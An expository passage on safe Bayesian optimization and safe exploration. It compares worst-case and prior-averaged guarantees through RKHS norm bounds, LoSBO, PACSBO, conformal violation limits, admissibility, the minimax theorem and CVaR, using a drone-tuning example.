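$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j),$$

together with limits of such sums that have a finite norm $\|f\|$. A single copy of the squared exponential kernel, a smooth bump of height 1, has norm 1.

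The norm limits how much the function can change between two inputs. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use this limit in place of a Lipschitz constant:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \|f\|\,\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}.$$

For the drone's kernel, the square root is at most $|x-x'|/\ell$. A function with norm at most $B$ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $B/\ell$. The inequality also shows how large the norm must be if the clearance falls from 1.5 metres to zero over a short distance:

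| Distance over which $g$ falls by 1.5 metres | Smallest possible norm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 300 |

### Two readings of the same band

Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger analysed the prior-averaged reading in 2010. They assume that $g$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the measurement noise is normal. Given the data, $g(x)$ is then normal with mean $m_t(x)$ and standard deviation $s_t(x)$, so it lies outside the band with probability at most $e^{-c_t^2/2}$. With $N$ possible settings, the probability that it leaves the band at any of them in round $t$ is at most $Ne^{-c_t^2/2}$. Let this equal $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, which adds up to $\delta$ over all rounds. Solving for the width factor gives

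$$c_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{N\pi^2t^2}{6\delta}}.$$

With 1,000 settings and $\delta = 0.01$, the width factor is 4.9 in the first round and 6.0 in the twentieth. The failure probability, at most 1%, is averaged over both the draw of $g$ and the noise.

The worst-case reading treats $g$ as one fixed function with norm at most $B$. Berkenkamp and colleagues adapt a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan, which for a single safety function gives

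$$c_t = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $R$ measures the size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The term $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could provide about the function. The probability is now over the noise alone, so the guarantee holds for every $g$ in the class. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that an adversary could choose the function, as long as the function's norm is within the bound.

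With $B = 10$, $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the width factor starts at 10.9 and grows with more measurements. The learner still calculates its mean and standard deviation from the kernel, but the theorem's guarantee no longer depends on the kernel describing how likely each function is.

In the drone example, the two kinds of assumption can lead to different decisions. After the first flight, the prior-averaged band with a factor of 4.9 lies above zero at 0.55, so the learner may fly there. Under the prior, the probability that this setting is unsafe is about 2 in a billion. But some fixed functions have $g(0.5)=1.5$ and $g(0.55)=-0.5$, and the smoothest of them has a norm of about 8.1. If one of these is the actual function, flying at 0.55 is certain to destroy the drone. With perfect measurements, the worst-case width factor is $B$. For $B=10$, the band at 0.55 reaches down to about −1,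 so the learner does not fly there.

### Why neither guarantee contains the other

A worst-case guarantee implies a prior-averaged one on the same class of functions. For the usual kernels, however, the fixed-function theorem does not cover functions drawn from the Gaussian process, however large $B$ is, because almost every draw has infinite norm.

To see why, write the kernel as

$$k(x,x') = \sum_i e_i(x)\,e_i(x'),$$

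where the functions $e_i$ form an orthonormal basis of its RKHS. A function $\sum_i a_i e_i$ has squared norm $\sum_i a_i^2$. A draw from the Gaussian process has the form $\sum_i Z_i e_i$, where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables, so its squared norm is

$$Z_1^2 + Z_2^2 + Z_3^2 + \cdots.$$

Each term adds 1 to the squared norm on average, so the first 100 terms give a norm of about 10 and the first 10,000 give a norm of about 100. The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many terms, so the norm is infinite with probability 1. The draw is still a continuous curve because the functions $e_i$ shrink quickly enough for the sum to converge.

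The functions with finite norm therefore have a total prior probability of zero. The prior-averaged theorem could fail for all of them without exceeding its 1% limit. The fixed-function theorem leaves out almost every function drawn from the prior, however large $B$ is. Kernels with finitely many terms are an exception. For example, if $g$ is a straight line through the origin with a normally distributed slope, every draw has a finite norm.

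SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings, and a draw from the prior restricted to that list has a finite norm. The average squared norm equals the number of settings. With 1,000 settings, a typical draw has a norm of about 32, so $B=10$ would cover practically none of the draws and $B=35$ practically all of them. With $B=35$, the worst-case theorem could also give a prior-averaged guarantee, but it would use a width factor of at least 35, when 5 or 6 is enough.

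### Credible sets that miss a fixed truth

Statisticians had already found a similar gap between guarantees that hold on average and guarantees for a fixed function. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the truth is drawn from the prior, the set contains it 95% of the time, averaged over the prior and the noise. With finitely many unknowns and plenty of data, the set usually also contains each fixed truth close to 95% of the time.

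Dennis Cox showed in 1993 that this can fail for a smooth curve with a Gaussian prior and noisy observations. For almost every curve drawn from the prior, the coverage of certain credible sets falls below any given positive level infinitely often as the number of observations grows. The average over curves can stay at 95% because only a minority of curves have poor coverage at any one sample size, but almost every curve is in that minority at some sample sizes. David Freedman gave examples in 1999 of such disagreement even in the simplest models with infinitely many unknowns.

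The results show that even a correct prior and unlimited data do not guarantee good coverage for the one curve a learner faces. These credible sets are regions around the posterior mean, usually based on total squared error. They are much less cautious than a band with a width factor of 5 or 6, so the results do not show that SafeOpt's band fails equally often.

### What happens at a cliff

A jump in $g$ violates the fixed-function assumption. As two inputs on either side of the jump approach each other, the square root in the norm inequality goes to zero but the difference in $g$ does not, so no finite norm can satisfy the inequality. The same argument works for any continuous kernel.

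Draws from a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel are continuous with probability 1, so the prior-averaged assumption rules out cliffs too. Cliffs can still be ruled out when the kernel is chosen to match a prior that is uncertain about where the cliff lies. At the level crossing, let $g$ be 1 where "go" is safe and 0 where it is fatal. Under the uniform prior, the average squared difference between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ is $|x-x'|$. Brownian motion, a Gaussian process with continuous paths, has the same average squared difference. An evaluator who chose a kernel by matching these averages would therefore give cliffs a probability of zero, even though every possible environment has one.

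A steep but continuous drop can be nearly as bad. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a constant at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a constant of 0.9999 divides the initial distance by about 22,000, while a constant of 1.0001 multiplies it by about 22,000. A performance measure based on this distance therefore changes steeply when the constant is near 1, which gives the measure a very large norm.

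### When the norm bound is wrong

An engineer needs a value for $B$ before the first test. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) review the known ways to describe the RKHS norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. They report that every implementation they know of uses a fixed width factor instead, typically 2, 3 or 4.

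Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant factor of 2 and no Lipschitz constant when they tuned two settings of a real quadrotor. The search range included settings that were certain to cause a crash, but in 30 experiments the algorithm never tested one below the safety limit. They note that a constant factor roughly limits the probability of failure in each round, not over the whole run. Thirty safe tests are also too few to show whether the failure rate is below 1%.

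To measure the failure rate, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. They counted a run as a failure if it tested any unsafe input. The versions that used a norm bound aimed for a failure probability of at most 1%, and replaced $\gamma$ with a quantity the learner can calculate from its data.

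| Version | Violations, average over functions | Violations on the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width factor of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| $B = 2.5$, too low | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| $B = 10$, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| $B = 20$, too high | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

With the bound set to $B=2.5$, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate is below the 1% target, but the rate on the worst function is more than 13 times the target. An evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that the algorithm was working as intended. The true worst-case rate may be even higher, since the experimenters generated only 100 functions.

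In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues generated 10,000 data sets for each of 100 functions of norm 10 and checked whether a band with a factor of 2 contained the whole function. It failed to do so 27% of the time on average, but the failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The average is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate for any particular function.

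The correct bound caused no violations in a million runs, but in 30% of them the algorithm never got started. Doubling the bound raised that share to 68%. An engineer who chooses a very high $B$ to be safe may therefore get a learner that cannot explore. In the cases Fiedler and colleagues consider, the engineer also cannot find a good value by trial and error, because even the first violation is unacceptable.

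### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to test, but not to decide which settings are safe. Suppose that $g$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and that no measurement is off by more than $E$. If a test at $x$ gives the value $y$, then for every other setting $x'$,

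$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - L\,|x-x'| \;\ge\; y - E - L\,|x-x'|.$$

LoSBO adds $x'$ to the safe set if the right-hand side is at least zero. For the drone, with $E = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, a measurement of 1.5 lets LoSBO add every setting within 0.14 of the measured one.

This is a worst-case guarantee with $\delta = 0$: it holds for every function and every sequence of measurement errors within the limits. The kernel, its length scale and the width factor can all be wrong without affecting safety, so the engineer can tune them freely to make the search faster.

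LoSBO caused no violations in the same experiments, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and found slightly better settings than the other versions. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the test functions themselves and added 10%. The experiments show how well LoSBO works with a good value of $L$, which an engineer may not have. If the drone's true constant were 20, settings as little as 0.07 away could be fatal, even though LoSBO would count everything within 0.14 as safe. Fiedler and colleagues also have no proof that LoSBO always explores well. They suspect it sometimes gets stuck, though they did not see this happen.

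LoSBO's assumption is stronger than Plaut and colleagues' local generalization in one respect, because the learner has to know $L$ to run the algorithm. But the learner needs no mentor, since it can tell from its own measurements how far it is from the safety threshold. A binary signal of success or crash would not be enough, because a function that jumps between two values has no finite $L$.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), an extended abstract for control engineers, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if their safety depends on a norm bound. It reuses the 2024 results, so it adds no new evidence. It suggests that engineers can derive $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak and colleagues reply that $L$ and the noise limit are usually unknown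 too, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues have the better case where physics directly limits the rate of change, as when a known top speed limits how fast a clearance can shrink. Without such a limit, replacing $B$ with $L$ does not solve the problem.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to let the learner estimate $B$ as it goes. The norm of the fitted curve $m_t$ tends to approach the true norm from below, so it is not a safe estimate. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) instead generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates their norms. In one example where the true norm is 1, the method requires a bound of at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

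Tokmak and colleagues' theorem assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. They acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this is false, especially when the norm is very large and there are few measurements. They prove a guarantee for the estimate of the norm, but leave the safety of the whole algorithm for later work.

The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues does prove safety, under the different assumption that the norm of the true function is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the simulated norms. If the learner simulates 1,000 functions, the true norm has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding all the simulated norms. The learner can discard some of the largest norms and still have a bound that is probably high enough.

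In a test on 200 random functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The experimenters generated these functions in much the same way as the learner generates its own, so the test is weak evidence about functions generated differently. With the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%, and there is a further 1% chance that the simulated functions are unrepresentative. A risk of up to 11% would be far too high for an engineer with only one drone.

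Estimating $B$ this way also changes the kind of guarantee. For a fixed function, the true norm is either below the estimate or above it. The 90% probability that the bound is high enough comes partly from treating the function as random, so it is an average over functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting, but argue that guessing $B$ in advance also imposes prior knowledge. It does, but a correct guess gives a guarantee for every function in the class, while their assumption allows the estimate to be too low every time for some functions.

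The 2025 algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A function may be smooth where it is safe and very rough where it is unsafe, as with the system that becomes unstable. A single norm for the whole range would then make the learner too cautious everywhere. The local version needs the same assumption to hold in each region.

### A limit on the share of unsafe tests

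Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about the safety function at all. They allow some violations and limit their share over the run. If the learner tests $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and can measure safety without error, they require

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : g(x_t) < 0\} \;\le\; \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a chosen rate above zero. With noisy measurements, this has to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise. The learner must still know one safe starting point, and it needs a known limit on how often the noise produces large errors.

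The method uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's uncertainty based on its past errors. Roughly, the learner becomes more cautious after an unsafe test and less cautious after a series of safe ones. This works even for a function that changes abruptly, because the learner adjusts its caution in response to results and does not have to predict every violation in advance.

The guarantee is worst-case because it holds for every safety function, but it limits only the rate of violations. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and 1,000 tests, it permits ten. A pharmaceutical company that tests molecules for side effects, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, may be able to accept this, but an engineer with a single drone cannot, because the first violation ends the run.

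Making $\alpha$ smaller does not remove the difficulty. To rule out even one violation in 1,000 tests, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.1%. With no assumption about $g$, any setting outside the known safe set might be fatal, as in Heaven or Hell, so only a learner that never leaves its initial settings is certain to avoid a violation.

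## Choosing between the average and the worst case

The main argument against worst-case guarantees is that they can demand so much caution that the learner becomes useless.

### Too cautious to act

Suppose a learner has a safe default and 1,000 untried actions. For each action, the class contains an environment in which only that action is fatal, and the learner cannot distinguish this environment from a harmless one until it tries the action. Under a worst-case guarantee at level $\delta$, the learner can ever try any given action with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it can leave its default in at most 0.1% of runs, even if every action is harmless. An evaluator who assigns each fatal environment a probability of $10^{-9}$ could let the learner try all 1,000 actions at an averaged risk of $10^{-6}$.

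If the class also contains an environment where every action, including the default, is fatal, every learner has a worst-case risk of 1 and the criterion cannot rank them. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with rewards, where an unrestricted opponent would choose an environment in which all rewards are zero. The paper therefore measures regret against an agent that knows the environment, since that agent would also earn nothing there. Similarly, measuring regret against a mentor means that a learner is not penalized for catastrophes the mentor could not avoid either. This does not help with the 1,000 untried actions, because a mentor who knows the environment would avoid the fatal one.

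The usual reply is to shrink the class, for example by assuming a Lipschitz constant $L$ or a single threshold. Supporters of averaging answer that this is also a prior. Foster and Rakhlin, who take the worst-case view, write that the class represents the learner's prior knowledge. An engineer who assumes that $L$ is at most 10 treats $L = 11$ as impossible, which is a stronger claim than giving it a low probability. The engineer may also have no sound way to choose the limit, as with the norm bound for Gaussian processes.

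Worst-case guarantees therefore depend on judgements about the world, but these can be less demanding than a full prior. An electrician may be sure that a pipe lies between 30 and 70 mm deep without being able to give a probability for each depth. A worst-case guarantee depends only on the range, so misjudging the probabilities within that range cannot invalidate the guarantee.

### Admissible learners

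A more theoretical argument for averaging comes from Abraham Wald. A learner is inadmissible if some other learner has no higher risk in any environment and a lower risk in at least one. There seems to be no reason to choose an inadmissible learner. A Bayes rule is a procedure that minimises the average risk under some prior. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) showed that, under certain conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every environment. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a modern form of this result, in which every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules.

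The warning light from the earlier example, which correctly indicates the fatal one of two actions 60% of the time, illustrates this:

| Rule | Risk if action 0 is fatal | Risk if action 1 is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the light | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Do the opposite | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always take action 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always take action 1 | 0 | 1 |

Doing the opposite of what the light suggests is inadmissible, since trusting the light is safer in both environments. The other three rules are admissible, and each is best on average under some prior. Trusting the light is best if the prior probability that action 0 is fatal lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Always taking action 1 is best above 0.6, and always taking action 0 is best below 0.4.

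Supporters of averaging conclude that anyone who picks a sensible learner is already acting as if they had a prior, and might as well state it. But the theorem guarantees only that such a prior exists, and it may be absurd. For example, a learner that ignores the light and always takes action 0 is a Bayes rule for someone certain that action 1 is fatal.

Admissibility also does not favour a low average over a low worst case. On the control panel with 1,000 switches, any learner's risks across the 1,000 environments add up to 1, so it can lower its risk in one environment only by raising it in another. Every learner is therefore admissible and minimises the average risk under equal weights, including the learner that always presses switch 1 and the one that presses a switch at random.

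A Bayes rule can also be inadmissible, as *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out. Suppose two actions are harmless in every environment with positive prior weight, but one is fatal in an environment with zero weight. Both have an average risk of zero, so choosing the dangerous one is a Bayes rule, even though the other is never worse and sometimes safer. A prior that leaves out no part of the class avoids this if the risk changes continuously between environments.

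*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes the conditions of Wald's theorem as quite strong, because they essentially require both losses and risks to vary smoothly. A cliff whose position can vary continuously does not meet this requirement, but cliffs cause no difficulty when the list of environments is finite. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), Lucien Le Cam later relaxed the theorem's conditions by replacing the assumption that losses are bounded with a weaker form of continuity.

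### One environment and an uncertain prior

The simplest argument for worst-case guarantees is that the learner faces only one environment. Whether it survives depends on its risk in that environment, but the average also includes its risks in environments it does not face.

A Bayesian can reply that nobody knows which environment is actual. If the evaluator has no information about the switches, 0.1% is a fair estimate of the chance that switch 1 is fatal. By that estimate, pressing switch 1 is no more dangerous than pressing a random switch. This reply holds if the evaluator's prior is sound, but the random learner is preferable because its risk stays at 0.1% even if the prior is wrong.

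The argument for the worst case therefore depends largely on how far one can trust the prior, and there is reason to trust it least about dangerous environments. Engineers have plenty of data about ordinary conditions but very little about fatal ones, which they try to avoid. Suppose a prior gives a weight of 0.1% to environments where the learner is certain to fail, and a better-informed person would give them 2%. The two priors differ by less than two percentage points on any question about the environment, but the second gives an averaged risk 20 times as high.

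A worst-case guarantee protects against wrong weights of this kind, but not against a class that leaves out the dangerous environment. At the level crossing, the class did not include the short uphill stretch that made the bracket rule unsafe. A designer could easily overlook that stretch for the same reason that someone might give it too little prior weight.

### One deployment and many

Averages are often justified by the long run. An insurer can lose money on one house because it earns money on thousands of others. A learner destroyed by a catastrophe has no later rounds in which to make up the loss, so this justification does not apply within a single run, though it sometimes applies across many separate runs.

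If a company installs a learner at 10,000 sites, each with its own independently drawn environment, and the averaged risk of catastrophe is 0.1% per site, it should expect about 10 catastrophes and will usually see between 4 and 16. If the company can bear those losses, the average is most of what it needs to know. This doesn't apply to 10,000 copies that share one environment, because they could all fail together if they don't know enough about it.

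Data from many deployments can also provide evidence for the prior. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a company that has run thousands of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, and can use them to form a prior for the next test. But a failed A/B test does little harm, and evidence about rare catastrophes is much harder to collect. It takes about 3,000 independent deployments without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the averaged risk is below 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million such deployments.

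Even a well-tested average may be the wrong figure for the people at one site. If they know their building is a type with unusually shallow pipes, their risk may be far above the company's average. If a learner will be deployed only once, there is no group of similar cases to average over.

### When the assumptions may fail

Someone who relies on a worst-case theorem still has to ask whether its assumptions are true. Let $q$ be the evaluator's probability that they are false, and let $r$ be the averaged risk of catastrophe in that case. If the theorem guarantees a risk of at most $\delta$ whenever its assumptions hold, the total risk is at most

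$$(1-q)\,\delta + q\,r \;\le\; \delta + q.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $q = 1\%$, the limit is 1.0001%. Lowering $\delta$ to $10^{-9}$ with a better proof would leave the limit at almost exactly 1%. The actual risk may be lower, because a false assumption does not always lead to a catastrophe. If it did so only one time in ten, the risk would be about 0.1%, still a thousand times the original $\delta$.

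*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument about scientific risk assessments in general. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may even be optimistic, since a statistical model of retractions from medical journals suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

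One example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The argument was in fact flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a larger risk.

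When a risk estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so Ord and colleagues reject the objection that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. To answer the objection that the problem has no solution because any argument could be flawed, they recommend using several independent arguments. If two theorems cover the same learner, and each theorem's assumptions have an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that neither theorem applies is 0.01%. The gain disappears if both theorems depend on the same estimate of $L$.

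Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. A learner would therefore compare the risk of acting with the risk of the default, which may also depend on assumptions that could be false.

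An evaluator therefore needs both worst-case and average-case reasoning. The theorem limits the risk in every environment of the class, and $q$ is a judgement, averaged over the evaluator's uncertainty, about whether the actual environment belongs to that class. Choosing $q$ is easier than specifying a full prior, because it requires one probability instead of a weight for every environment.

### The minimax theorem

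The minimax theorem connects the two criteria mathematically. Write $p_A(\mu)$ for the risk of learner $A$ in environment $\mu$. Under suitable conditions,

$$\inf_A\,\sup_{\mu}\; p_A(\mu) \;=\; \sup_w\,\inf_A \sum_\mu w(\mu)\,p_A(\mu).$$

On the left-hand side, the designer chooses a learner, and an opponent then picks the worst environment for it. On the right-hand side, the opponent first announces a prior, and the designer then chooses the best learner for that prior. A prior that maximises the right-hand side is called least favourable.

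In the warning-light example, let $w$ be the prior probability that action 0 is fatal. The lowest possible average risk is the smallest of $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. This is largest, at 0.4, when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so every prior in that range is least favourable. Trusting the light gives a worst-case risk of 0.4, and no learner can do better, so the lowest possible worst-case risk equals the lowest possible average risk under a least favourable prior.

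When the conditions fail, the two sides can be as far apart as 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer must choose the height of a flood wall, and the highest flood it will face could be any whole number of metres, with no upper limit. Under any prior, a tall enough wall makes the averaged risk as small as the engineer likes, so the right-hand side is 0. But for any wall, a higher flood is possible. Choosing the height at random doesn't help, because the chance that the flood overtops the wall approaches 1 as the flood gets higher. The left-hand side is therefore 1.

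For finite sets of environments, states and actions, a fixed number of steps and known rewards, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal for regret. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends this to continuous ranges of environments, provided that regret is bounded, the set of environments is compact (such as a closed interval, but not an endless range of flood heights), and each learner's regret changes continuously from one environment to the next. The last condition fails for a robot that always cuts to 40 mm, because its risk jumps from 1 to 0 as the depth of the pipe passes 40 mm. The two sides may still be equal in such a case, but this theorem does not prove it.

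The learner must also be free to randomise. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk* (2022) notes that it is easy to find problems where the equality fails without randomisation. Heaven or Hell is one such problem. A learner with a fixed opening move has a worst-case risk of 1, but the highest average risk any prior can force on such learners is 1/2.

### Why a least favourable prior is not a belief

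The theorem describes the best worst-case learner in terms of a prior, but this does not by itself support Bayesian methods. A prior is least favourable because it makes the problem hard, whether or not it is plausible. If action 0 had been fatal in 95% of similar past cases, the least favourable priors for the warning light would still lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

Kleine Buening and colleagues calculated approximate least favourable priors for slot machines with several arms and found that these priors depend heavily on the number of arms and on how much the player values future rewards. A reasonable belief about how often an arm pays out should not change because the player becomes more patient.

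Even the correct least favourable prior may not produce a safe learner. In Heaven or Hell, this prior gives each environment a probability of a half. Always taking action 0 then has the lowest possible average risk, but is certain to be fatal in one of the two environments. Only choosing between the two actions with equal probability achieves the best worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the best response to the worst prior need not be a minimax policy. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by adding a penalty that makes the objective strongly convex, which allows the designer to recover a worst-case solution from the least favourable prior.

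The theorem is still useful for showing what is possible. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) studies a game in which an opponent chooses the losses, and uses the theorem to analyse the Bayesian version of the game instead. The player's strategy in that analysis depends on the prior, as with Thompson Sampling. This approach shows that a good algorithm exists for the original game but, as *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) notes, does not provide one.

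### Averages over a set of priors

An evaluator can also choose a criterion between the average and the worst case. One option, which Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed in the middle of the twentieth century, is to use a set of plausible priors, written $\Gamma$. The Γ-minimax criterion ranks each learner by its highest average risk under any prior in the set:

$$\sup_{w \in \Gamma}\;\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,p(\mu).$$

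If $\Gamma$ contains only one prior, this is the ordinary average. If it contains every prior on the class, it is the worst case.

Suppose an evaluator has a preferred prior $w$ but thinks that up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its weight could be in the wrong place. Then $\Gamma$ contains every mixture of $w$, with weight $1-\varepsilon$, and any other prior on the class, with weight $\varepsilon$. The highest average risk is

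$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,p(\mu) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\sup_\mu p(\mu),$$

because the most harmful choice is to move all the misplaced weight to the most dangerous environment. The criterion is then a weighted combination of the average and the worst case. In 1952, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested a related approach called restricted Bayes, which looks for a low average among learners whose largest risk is below a fixed limit.

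### Averages over the worst environments

Another option is to average only over the most dangerous environments. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that gives the average loss in the worst cases. Applied to environments, it is the average risk in the worst fraction $\beta$ of the prior weight:

$$\max_{v\,\le\,w/\beta}\;\sum_\mu v(\mu)\,p(\mu).$$

Here $v$ is a prior that gives each environment at most $1/\beta$ times its weight under $w$. The maximizing $v$ puts as much weight as this limit allows on the most dangerous environments. This makes CVaR a special case of the Γ-minimax criterion. The limit also implies that CVaR is at most $\delta/\beta$ when the average risk is $\delta$, so an average risk of 0.1% still allows a risk of 10% in the worst 1% of environments.

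Here are the figures for the three learners on the control panel, with $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both set to 1%:

| Learner | Average | Highest average with 1% of the weight misplaced | Average over the worst 1% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses switch 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% | 100% |
| Presses one of the first ten at random | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Presses any switch at random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

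Both criteria favour the learner that presses a switch at random, which the plain average cannot do. But CVaR at 1% does not distinguish certain death in one environment from a 10% risk of death in each of ten. The evaluator also needs a prior to determine which environments make up the worst 1%, so CVaR provides no protection in environments missing from that prior.

The CVaR depends on whether the tail consists of environments or of individual outcomes. Suppose the evaluator draws an environment, lets the learner run, and records a 1 for a catastrophe and a 0 otherwise. With an average risk of 0.1%, the worst 1% of outcomes include every catastrophe, and a tenth of those outcomes are catastrophes, so the CVaR is 10% for all three learners. For a yes-or-no loss, the CVaR over outcomes is the average divided by $\beta$, up to a maximum of 1, so it adds no information to the average.

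Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, prove bounds on the CVaR of regret over individual outcomes. Their tail covers the draw of the environment together with the noise and the learner's own randomness. Regret can take many values, so here the CVaR does add information to the average. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $A$ actions. With three states, the authors' lower bound under the hardest prior is of order

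$$H\sqrt{AK\,\ln(1/\beta)}.$$

Their upper bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}$, or 2.1 for the worst 1%, ignoring constants and other logarithms. They obtain it from an algorithm that uses no prior. Its regret stays below a certain limit with high probability in every environment, and therefore also on average under any prior. But the constants are so large that, with two actions and ten steps per episode, the upper bound for the worst 1% falls below the largest possible regret only after more than a billion episodes.

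These bounds limit regret rather than catastrophe. Each episode starts afresh, so the most a learner can lose in one episode is that episode's reward. A regret of order $H\sqrt{AK}$ allows about $\sqrt{AK}$ completely wasted episodes, or about 1,400 in a million with two actions. If a single wasted episode could destroy the learner, a bound of this size would not show that the learner was likely to survive.
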